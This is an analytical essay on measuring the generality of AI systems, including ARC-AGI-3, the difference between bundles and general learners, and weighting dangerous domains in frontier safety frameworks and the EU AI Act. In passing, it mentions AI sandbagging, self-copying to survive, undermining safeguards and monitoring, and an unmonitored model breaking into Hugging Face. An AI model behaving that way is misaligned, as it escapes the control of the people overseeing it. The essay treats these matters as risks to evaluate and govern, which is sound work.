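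It also helps to calculate the result for a range of similarity values. For the system in the earlier example, on the list of nine domains, the maximum D is 4.00 if parts of the same subject have a similarity of 0.5, and 3.07 if they have a similarity of 0.95. A rule that covered systems above 2.5 would include it in either case. This is an improvement on the plain count, which runs from 3 to 8 depending on the list. But if the threshold were 3.5, the system would be covered at a similarity of 0.6 (D = 3.72) and not at 0.8 (D = 3.30). The parties would then argue about the similarity value, as they had about the list.

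Weights from outside the list of domains are worth using when the evaluator already cares about what they measure, such as the number of jobs a system could affect. They are also harder to manipulate, since a developer can't easily change how many nurses a country employs.

A difficulty scale is most useful where difficulty has an obvious measure, such as the number of digits in a multiplication or the number of items to remember. Comparing the difficulty of a contract dispute and a geometry proof is much harder, and lawyers and mathematicians asked to rate both may disagree about which is more difficult.

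## Can a count tell one general learner from a bundle of narrow systems?

Suppose a company trains 57 separate programs, each competent in only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and adds a switch that sends each question to the right program. This product is a bundle of narrow systems. Another company trains a single model that gets the same score in every subject. Both products get the same breadth count, so the count can't distinguish the bundle from the single model.

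No other formula that uses only the scores on a fixed list can tell the two products apart either. A weighted count, a geometric mean, a count adjusted for similarity and a measure based on difficulty all start from the same scores, so each gives both products the same result. A longer list doesn't change this, because the first company could train 285 programs for the 285 subfields in *SuperGPQA*. Building that many programs would be more expensive, so someone who knows that a system passes all 285 might reasonably guess that it isn't a bundle, but that guess relies on an assumption about the company's budget, which the count doesn't measure.

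### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took this argument to its limit. He imagined programmers who list every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keep those in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored sequence that begins with it and types the next sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds a sequence that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

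This machine could keep up a sensible conversation about anything for an hour. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He also describes a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The grandmasters supply all the brilliance in his games. The switch in a bundle works in much the same way, passing each task to a narrow system that handles it.

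If the maker of a bundle keeps dividing it, from one program per subject to one per subfield and finally one per question, the result is Block's machine, where each program only stores an answer. The 57 programs need not just store answers. A good law program might reason well about cases that nobody has written down, so Block's verdict on his machine doesn't apply to it. The bundle can be intelligent within each subject and still have no way to learn a new one.

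The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but an evaluator deals only with machines that exist. If such a machine copes with conversations too numerous to store, it must be doing something other than looking up replies. Other critics reject the conclusion of *Psychologism and Behaviorism* outright. One response, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes.

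The objection about size doesn't apply to a fixed test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and its answer key is one letter per question, so a program could easily store it.

### Correlations without a common cause

Several factor analyses of AI benchmarks found one large general factor. This could be a sign that a single ability lies behind all the scores, but it can't show whether a particular system is one general learner or a bundle of narrow systems. A factor describes differences between many systems, and each system contributes only one row of scores, so a bundle and a single model with the same scores would contribute identical rows.

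Even a large collection of bundles could produce a general factor. Suppose 100 companies each build a bundle of 57 programs, and some companies have far more money than others. The rich companies' programs will be better in every subject, so scores in law and virology will rise and fall together across the 100 products, even though no law program shares anything with a virology program.

Psychologists found the same problem in human intelligence tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can all correlate without a general ability. In his model, the mind contains many small independent elements, which he later called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds and each test uses 60 at random. Two tests then share 36 bonds on average, and the correlation between them is 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analyst who saw correlations of about 0.6 between every pair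 of tests would report one general factor, although the scores have 100 separate causes. In a language model, the bonds might be facts, word meanings and calculation tricks.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes reading easier. With only two abilities, the model settles at

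x₁ = K₁ + cx₂

x₂ = K₂ + cx₁

where x is the level an ability reaches, K is the level it would have reached alone, and c is how much it gains from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 2c / (1 + c²). When c is 0.5, that is 0.8.

Mutualism requires learning in one domain to help in another, which can't happen between programs trained separately. If mutualism explains a language model's correlated scores, the model is a general learner even though it has no central general ability. Under the bonds model, scores correlate because the tests overlap. Differences in budget could produce the same correlation of 0.8, so an evaluator who wants to know the cause has to look at how the systems learn.

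### Agent57, Gato and other systems in between

DeepMind has built something close to the 57 programs, but for games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first AI agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari test. Agent57 is a single learning method, but it trains a separate network for each game, so it produces 57 networks without a switch. The network trained to play Pong can't play Skiing competently.

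The general part here is the method, since nobody had to redesign it for each game. It is also very slow. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years at the console's 60 frames per second.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks. It plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Reed and colleagues distinguish between using the same design for every task, which was common, and using the same trained network for every task, which was rare. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

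The "experts" were mostly specialist agents, and Gato learned its games and simulated robot tasks by imitating recordings of these agents. So much of its breadth came from a large collection of narrow systems. Combining everything in one network also made it worse at Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44.

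A mixture-of-experts model is better described as one learner with an internal division of labour than as a bundle of narrow systems, though its structure resembles a bundle. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each word or part of a word to a few of them. Developers train the router and the experts together on the same text, and the experts usually don't correspond to subjects such as law or medicine. Two words in the same sentence of a contract may go to different experts.

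Some products send whole requests to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began sending easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. Each of these models can handle law, medicine and programming, so ChatGPT became a bundle of general systems rather than 57 specialists.

### Learning a new domain from a little practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it by supplying enough training data or hand-coding the solution.

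To apply this idea, an evaluator first makes sure the developer can no longer change the system. The evaluator then gives the system a small amount of practice in a domain that is new to it, records how its score rises, and does the same with people new to the domain for comparison. A bundle of 57 subject programs would fail because nothing in it can learn. If the new domain were bridge design, the switch might send the questions to the physics program, but practice would not improve the answers.

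The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a test on this principle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 135 small games, of which 110 are not public. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The score for completing a level is essentially

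(h/a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI system took. If a person needed 10 actions and the system took 100, the score is 1 per cent. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing.

AI systems improved quickly on this test in 2026. The March figure below comes from the foundation's paper, the July figure from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

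| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries from one move to the next only the notes it chose to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

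The standard setup is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. The adapted setup is a better measure of learning, since a player who forgets what it has found out about the rules can't learn the game. With it, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization, but does not consider the model an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

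A high subject count would not have predicted these results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes models that scored above 90 per cent in many MMLU subjects but below 20 per cent on the earlier puzzle test, ARC-AGI-2. Its conclusion that breadth of knowledge and reasoning about new problems are "orthogonal" goes too far, because later models are good at both. But for a time, an evaluator who knew only the subject scores would have badly overestimated how well models handled unfamiliar puzzles.

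### Could a bundle pass ARC-AGI-3?

A bundle of narrow systems easily passes the public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 by replaying moves that people had made. The program is a small version of Block's machine, and it would be useless on a private game. Instructions and tools written for particular games can have a similar effect. With one such set, which the foundation calls the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another.

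Zeng and colleagues reached 99 per cent on the public games by switching between two general models. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, and if it scored below 80 on a game, Claude Fable 5 played too and the better score counted. This method depends on the score, so it wouldn't work for someone who wants legal advice and has no answer key to score it against.

The private games are a much better test, but a bundle could still pass if one of its parts specialised in learning small grid games. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a program on them. The foundation suspects something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' scheme for turning numbers into colours even though that scheme wasn't in its instructions.

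Contest entries show how far a specialised system can get. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It is far too small to be a useful general assistant. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a system built for the contest. That system is harder to classify because it uses a general language model, with some of its experts removed to save memory. It learns each game without changing the model's weights, by testing ideas about the rules and writing the results to files.

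A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can learn new grid games quickly. To show that it can learn quickly in general, an evaluator would have to run similar tests in very different domains, such as an invented language, an unfamiliar laboratory instrument and the accounting rules of an imaginary country. The developer should not know the domains in advance, or it could build a narrow system for each.

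### Tasks that combine domains

An evaluator can also set problems that need two domains at once. A medical negligence case, for example, requires deciding whether a doctor missed a sign that a competent colleague would have noticed, and whether the law treats that as negligence. A simple switch would send the whole case to either the law program or the medicine program, and neither could finish it.

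A problem that combines two domains is harder than either half alone, so the evaluator should first test the halves separately. If a system gets 90 per cent of the medical halves and 90 per cent of the legal halves right, and the failures are unrelated, it should get about 81 per cent of the whole cases right. A result of 40 per cent would mean that it has trouble combining the halves.

The company could train a specialist in medical negligence, but it couldn't do this for every combination, because the 57 subjects form 29,260 even counting only groups of three. The company would do better to replace the switch with a planner that divides each problem among the specialists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement for writing a financial report. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes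 code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns these jobs and combines the results.

So a bundle with a good planner can pass this test when the problem divides neatly, but many problems don't. In the negligence case, the legal standard determines which medical facts matter, and an unexpected medical fact may raise a new legal question. The planner needs enough competence in both fields to detect these connections. The more competent it is in both, the less accurate it is to call the whole system a bundle of narrow parts, because the planner itself has become a general system.

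### Transfer and the cost of one more domain

If a system is one learner, training it in one domain can change what it does in another. This can't happen in a strict bundle of separate programs, because training the law program more leaves the medicine program unchanged. But even in a single network, the change may not be useful, as Gato showed.

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data for a smaller version of Gato. They gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with three other networks of the same size. One had trained only on tasks from the same family as the held-out task, one only on text and images, and one had no earlier training.

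| New task | Effect of training on everything |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | Best of the four |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best of the four, by a smaller margin |
| Collecting apples in a three-dimensional world | No better than training on the same family of tasks |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training |

Training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole task and worsened the assembly result. It did help with the apple task, perhaps because the pictures in that task look fairly natural. Reed and colleagues suggest that the boxing game looks too different from everything else in the data.

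The results were better with a real robot arm. Gato had only seen demonstrations of stacking a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, while a network without earlier training succeeded in 1 attempt out of 200. Most of that benefit probably came from the very similar task Gato already knew. In these experiments, therefore, Gato was a single network whose skills helped each other mainly when they were similar. It is also a small model from 2022, so its results are weak evidence of how much transfer there is in the models of late 2026.

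*Kinetix* (2024) gives an agent trained on many random physics tasks extra training on individual tasks, and compares it with specialists trained on those tasks from scratch. The general agent learned much better on three of the four tasks examined in detail, including two, walking and hopping, that it could not do at all before the extra training. On the fourth, it learned more slowly than the specialist.

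Experiments like these require access to the training process, which outside evaluators often lack. They may find it easier to measure what one more domain costs. The useful figure is a ratio:

cost ratio = cost of adding the domain to the system / cost of training a new program for that domain alone

The ratio is the number of examples a system needs to pass a new domain divided by the number an untrained program needs. If the system needs 200 and an untrained program needs 10,000, the ratio is 0.02. In a strict bundle of narrow systems, the ratio is about 1, because adding a domain means training a new program. For a good general learner, it should be well below 1 in most domains, and it may fall further as the system learns more.

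The evaluator has to measure how much training a new task takes, both for the existing program and for a new one. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that a robot system trained on 240 tasks learned further real tasks from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations each. But the ratio of the two amounts also depends on how many demonstrations a new program would have needed. The two programs must use the same learning method as well. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that scored 262 in Bowling after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 240 after 90 billion. The newer agent needed fewer frames because its learning method was better, not because it had learned from other games.

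ARC-AGI-3 used a related idea to check that its games were distinct. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If the shortest program for each game has 400 lines, the pair would be flagged only if a program of 400 lines or fewer solved both, which means the second game would have to add no lines. This test catches near-copies but misses a lot of overlap. An evaluator could instead measure how much two domains share by reporting how many extra lines the second one takes.

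A bundle could get a low cost ratio if its maker started each new program from a copy of an existing one. The new program would benefit from what the old one had learned, which is real transfer, even though the two are separate afterwards. A bundle could also learn new domains if one of its parts trained new specialists on request. It would probably learn more slowly than a model that can pick up a game in a few dozen moves, but the difference would be in speed and cost.

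### Does the difference matter for safety?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report that people could get everything they want from superintelligent AI without building one all-purpose agent. They could instead use many separate services, such as one that translates, one that designs circuits and one that develops new services. Each would do a limited task and then stop. Nobody would have to trust one system with broad abilities and long-term goals of its own, and the services could check one another's work.

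A bundle has practical advantages too. If the chemistry program gives dangerous advice, the company can disconnect it and leave the other 56 running. With a single network, the company would have to train it to refuse, and the knowledge would probably remain. A fault in one specialist also stays in one domain, unless the specialists are copies of the same model.

The uses of fixed-purpose systems are also easier to predict. A regulator can ask what each part of a bundle is for, but nobody can list the purposes of a system that learns tasks its developer never thought of. Before the AI Act settled on separate rules for models and for systems built from them, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* proposed counting a system as general-purpose only if it can do a range of tasks "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained".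 The paper describes bundling many fixed-purpose systems as another way of being general, but its definition excludes such bundles.

Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues expect that broad abilities may come from many limited systems, but they find this much less reassuring than he does. They argue that an AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that pass work to one another, and that cost makes this more likely because a cheap specialist is often good enough. Perhaps no company would have designed the whole system, so none would have tested it. The change could also be sudden. If someone introduced a planner much better at dividing tasks, agents that had been harmless for months might together gain a new ability.

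This weakens the claim that only a general learner can handle unforeseen tasks. A group of agents can do an unforeseen task if each step is already known to at least one of them, which is true of many tasks. But a fixed group still can't do a step that none of its members knows or can learn.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks of agents that routinely solve problems no single member can solve, across enough domains to qualify as general. Someone still has to decide which domains to include and how many are enough, but the proposal improves on testing each agent separately. If one agent can write convincing letters, another can imitate voices and a third can move money, but none can carry out a fraud alone, an evaluator will find the danger only by testing them together.

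For a harm that an evaluator has already thought of, what the system can do matters more than its internal structure. A bundle that can break into a hospital's computers is as dangerous to the hospital as a single model that does it equally well. The structure matters more for harms that nobody has tested for. Scores on a fixed list are weak evidence of what a general learner will be able to do after a week in a new setting, so a company that deploys one should repeat its tests as the system gains experience. With a bundle, the company should repeat them whenever it adds a specialist or changes the planner.

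## Should dangerous domains count for more than others?

In an unweighted count of domains, a system gets the same credit for knowing art history as for being able to attack a power station's computers. This is strange if the count is meant to decide which systems need oversight. Cyber attack and biological weapons are dangerous-capability domains, meaning that competence in them could enable severe harm. A regulator can treat these domains differently from the rest in several ways.

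The most obvious way to give dangerous domains more weight is a weighted sum, in which each one counts as several ordinary domains. Another is a trigger, which applies the rules to any system that is competent in even one dangerous domain. The regulator can also leave the breadth count unchanged and report the result of a separate danger test beside it.

### Ten domains, two of them dangerous

Suppose two of the ten domains on a list are dangerous. System A passes only the eight ordinary domains, and System B, a narrow tool, passes only the two dangerous ones. If each dangerous domain has weight w and each ordinary one has weight 1, A scores 8 and B scores 2w, so B outscores A when w is more than 4.

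| System | Plain count | Weighted sum, w = 3 | Weighted sum, w = 5 | Trigger | Count with separate danger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | Not set off | 8, no danger found |
| B | 2 | 6 | 10 | Set off | 2, dangerous |

The weight alone decides which system ranks higher. The trigger catches B at any weight, because it doesn't add anything up.

Raising the weight can also exempt a system from the rules. Suppose a law covers systems that get more than half the maximum score of 8 + 2w. If w is 3, A has 8 of 14 points and B has 6, so the law covers only A. If w is 5, A has 8 of 18 points and B has 10, so the law covers only B, and no value of w would make it cover both.

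A tool that passes just one dangerous domain scores w, so it outranks A only if w is more than 8. With a weight that high, any system with a dangerous ability outranks every system without one, so the weighted sum works like a trigger but takes more calculation.

The weight B needs to overtake A also depends on how finely the domains are divided. If the evaluator splits one dangerous domain into two and B passes both parts, B scores 3w and overtakes A at a weight of 2.67 instead of 4. The split does not change whether B sets off the trigger.

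Reporting the danger test separately is most useful when breadth and danger call for different duties. A law could require documentation for broad systems and tight security for dangerous ones. System A would then need documentation, system B would need tight security, and a system that passed all ten domains would need both.

### Why danger might deserve extra weight

People regulate technology largely to prevent harm, so a measure that ignores harm may direct regulators to the wrong systems. A narrow biological design tool is the clearest example. It might pass in one domain on a long list and in none of MMLU's, no matter how much it could help a competent biologist who wanted to hurt people. A count that weights all domains equally would rank it below a chatbot that is mediocre at everything.

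Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, similarly argues that a general model that trails the best ones on tests of general ability may still help someone carry out a cyber attack, and that its general score wouldn't reveal this.

The EU AI Act takes some account of how dangerous a domain is. It adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its *Annex XIII* lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model belongs in that class. The list includes the number of tasks a model can do without further training and the type of data it handles, such as biological sequences.

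But the EU AI Act applies the systemic-risk class only to general-purpose models. A model must be broad before its danger is assessed, so these rules would not cover system B. Giving biology a high weight in the second step would not change this, because the first step would already have excluded the tool.

### Why the weight is hard to justify

A natural way to weight a domain is by its expected harm, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its cost. Suppose misuse of a system's skill in an ordinary domain costs society an average of 1 million dollars a year. One expert thinks that skill in a dangerous domain adds a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an attack that costs 10 billion dollars. The expected harm is then 10 million dollars a year, so the dangerous domain gets 10 times the weight of the ordinary one. A second expert puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, which gives it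 only 0.1 times the weight. The two experts would rank A and B in opposite orders, and neither has many past attacks to use as evidence.

Disagreement this large is realistic. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) note in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that there is no consensus on how likely or severe the risks from the most capable models are.

Even one company can have two definitions of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage.

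Weights also cover only the dangers that someone has listed. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions make sense for a company that has to run tests, but they leave out harms that build up slowly or that nobody knows how to measure. A broad system is more likely to have uses that no list mentions, which is a reason to keep counting ordinary domains.

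The most basic objection is that some harms require several ordinary skills at once. Suppose there are only four skills, with weights a, b, c and d. Writing convincing letters and imitating voices are harmless alone but together enable fraud. Programming and knowledge of computer networks together enable a break-in. The other pairs are harmless.

| The system's skills | Weighted sum | Harm |
|---|---|---|
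| Letters and voices | a + b | Fraud |
| Programming and networks | c + d | Break-in |
| Letters and programming | a + c | None |
| Voices and networks | b + d | None |

No weights can put both harmful pairs above a threshold and both harmless pairs below it. The weights of the two harmful pairs add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the weights of the two harmless pairs, so the same sum would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold.

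An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the whole harmful task instead of the skills behind it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, for example, refer to attacks that a model carries out from beginning to end. But this approach doesn't cover harms that nobody has foreseen.

### A weight is not the same as influence

Statisticians have long argued about weights in composite indices, such as rankings of countries by quality of life. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains that the weights in a weighted sum determine how much of one component makes up for a lack of another, which is different from how important each component is.

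Fourati and the handbook both discuss the geometric mean as a way to limit how much one high score can make up for several low ones.

A domain can also have a large weight without affecting the ranking. If the two dangerous domains each have a weight of 5, they make up 10 of the 18 possible points. But if every system an evaluator tests fails both, the ranking depends only on the eight ordinary domains.

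A 2025 proposal for the AI Act shows how a test's weight can differ from its influence in practice. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it for the Joint Research Centre to help identify models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They combined four tests into one score, using principal component analysis on 33 models to set the weights. The weights were nearly equal, between 0.233 and 0.264.

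These weights apply to standardised scores, in which each test's results are divided by their spread. For ordinary scores, written as fractions of 1, the evaluator multiplies each score by the number in the table, adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

| Test | Content | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
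| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

A gain of ten percentage points on GPQA-diamond adds 0.33 to the total, while the same gain on HumanEval adds only 0.20. The models' scores were closer together on GPQA-diamond, so standardising makes each point on that benchmark count for more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative threshold, and nine of the 33 models reached it. The data are a rough demonstration. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering.

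The proposed score gives more weight to tests that better separate strong models from weak ones, and none of its four tests measures a dangerous ability. The proposal also allows the regulator to weight the tests by importance instead, but that would bring back the dispute about expected harm.

To save money, they would test models in stages, starting with MMLU-Pro, and exempt any model that scores below 65 per cent on it. A model that scored 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 70 on GPQA-diamond, 95 on the mathematics test and 97 on HumanEval would be exempt after the first test, even though its total of 2.81 would be higher than that of all but one of the 33 models.

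A minimum score makes sense for competence, because a serious weakness can make a system useless for many jobs. But a system that is excellent at cyber attack is dangerous even if it knows no history, so a regulator concerned with danger should look at the system's highest dangerous score. In Fourati's family of averages, the result approaches the highest score as the setting p becomes very large. A trigger is the extreme case at that upper end, where low scores in other domains can't offset a dangerously high one.

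### What companies and the EU do

Most existing frameworks use triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an AI evaluation organisation, lists commitments to halt development if a model develops a worrying capability before the company has safeguards for it. The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, names four risks that providers of systemic-risk models must always assess.

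| Framework | Risk categories | Levels in each category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Two |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; an AI undermining human control | One or two |
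| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Set by the provider |

The frameworks cover much the same dangers but divide them differently. The Code has one entry for loss of control, while OpenAI divides roughly the same area into five. It tracks self-improvement and keeps four others on a research list: acting alone for long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests, copying itself to survive, and undermining safeguards. Nuclear and radiological threats are also on the research list, separate from biological and chemical ones, which brings OpenAI's total to eight entries. If every entry counted equally, loss of control would make up 25 per cent of the Code's list and 63 per cent of OpenAI's.

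The number of entries on the list matters much less with a trigger, because one serious danger is enough to set it off. Dividing a category can still make the trigger more sensitive, because a system that fails the whole category on average may pass one of its parts.

More categories also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless system 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of two tests will flag it about 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten will flag it about 40 per cent of the time. A company with many narrow triggers therefore needs more accurate tests or a second check before it acts.

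Some conditions in OpenAI's rules also combine categories. OpenAI warns that a model with both cyber skill and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model could therefore reach the "High" level in biology without triggering those safeguards.

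Setting a trigger for manipulation is harder because good tests are scarce. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber attack, weapons and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It prefers to watch for influence campaigns after release. That is reasonable for campaigns OpenAI can detect, but it means a model's skill at manipulation would not by itself delay release.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap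 and risk reports, with provisions for external review. A risk report can cover how dangers combine, which a trigger can't, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what result would stop a release.

### The trigger at OpenAI in August 2026

Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, put the company's cyber trigger to a real test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to receive that rating.

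OpenAI did not use a weighted sum, and Astra's results in law or medicine were irrelevant. It also acted before it was certain. This was cautious, because waiting for proof would have meant more weeks of work under weaker security.

The case is less reassuring about who decides when development must stop. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it announced a pause on only some activities. Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

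The same article describes a failure that no choice of weights would have prevented, because a trigger works only if someone tests the model before it does harm. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computation.

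### Counting users as well as abilities

A system's danger also depends on how many people use it. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and argue that wide use creates risks even when a model is not especially capable. A chatbot with a slight political bias might change the mind of one user in 10,000. At that rate, it would probably change no minds among 1,000 users, but about 10,000 among 100 million.

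The AI Act already considers reach in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger and colleagues propose that large providers report each month how many people send a model more than a set number of requests. They admit that this count could be too low when millions of people use the model through one customer's app, so they would also collect figures from the app's provider.

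Multiplying each domain's weight by the number of users works only for harms that grow with use. A biological attack might need just one user who intends harm. Multiplying by reach would make a dangerous model with 50 users look safe next to a harmless one with 50 million. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that its smaller harms are almost certainly happening already, so they propose it as one criterion among several.

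Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that combines tests of general ability with tests for specific dangers. All general-purpose models would first take a cheap round of tests, including checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that do well enough, show a warning sign or are meant for a high-risk use would go on to expensive tests of cyber and weapons risks.

This would save a lot of money, but it partly defeats his own argument. A model of modest general ability that is good at cyber attack could be exempt after the first round unless someone had already identified its use as high-risk. Adding one cheap test for each serious danger to the first round would help to catch such models.

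### Do dangerous and general abilities rise together?

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be strong predictors of generality, capability and systemic risk. The Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations in training, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. One number can predict all three properties only if they tend to rise together.

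The best-known early evidence that hazardous knowledge increases with general ability comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The paper scored each language model's general capability using the first principal component of its results on ordinary benchmarks, and compared this score with the model's results on tests related to safety. Models with higher general scores also did better on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper's main purpose was to warn that companies could present ordinary progress as progress in safety, because many supposed safety tests mostly measured general ability.

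Those models are now old, and answering questions about an attack is much easier than carrying one out, so results from 2026 are more informative. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The simulation had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack.

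General ability rose over the same period, but unevenly. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at learning unfamiliar games, but it was only 6 points ahead on Artificial Analysis' overall index and somewhat worse on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval. A regulator who had seen only the 6-point difference would not have guessed that the newer model could get through a network that the older one never had. General scores therefore indicate reasonably well which of two models is more dangerous, but they are poor at showing when a model becomes able to do a particular dangerous task.

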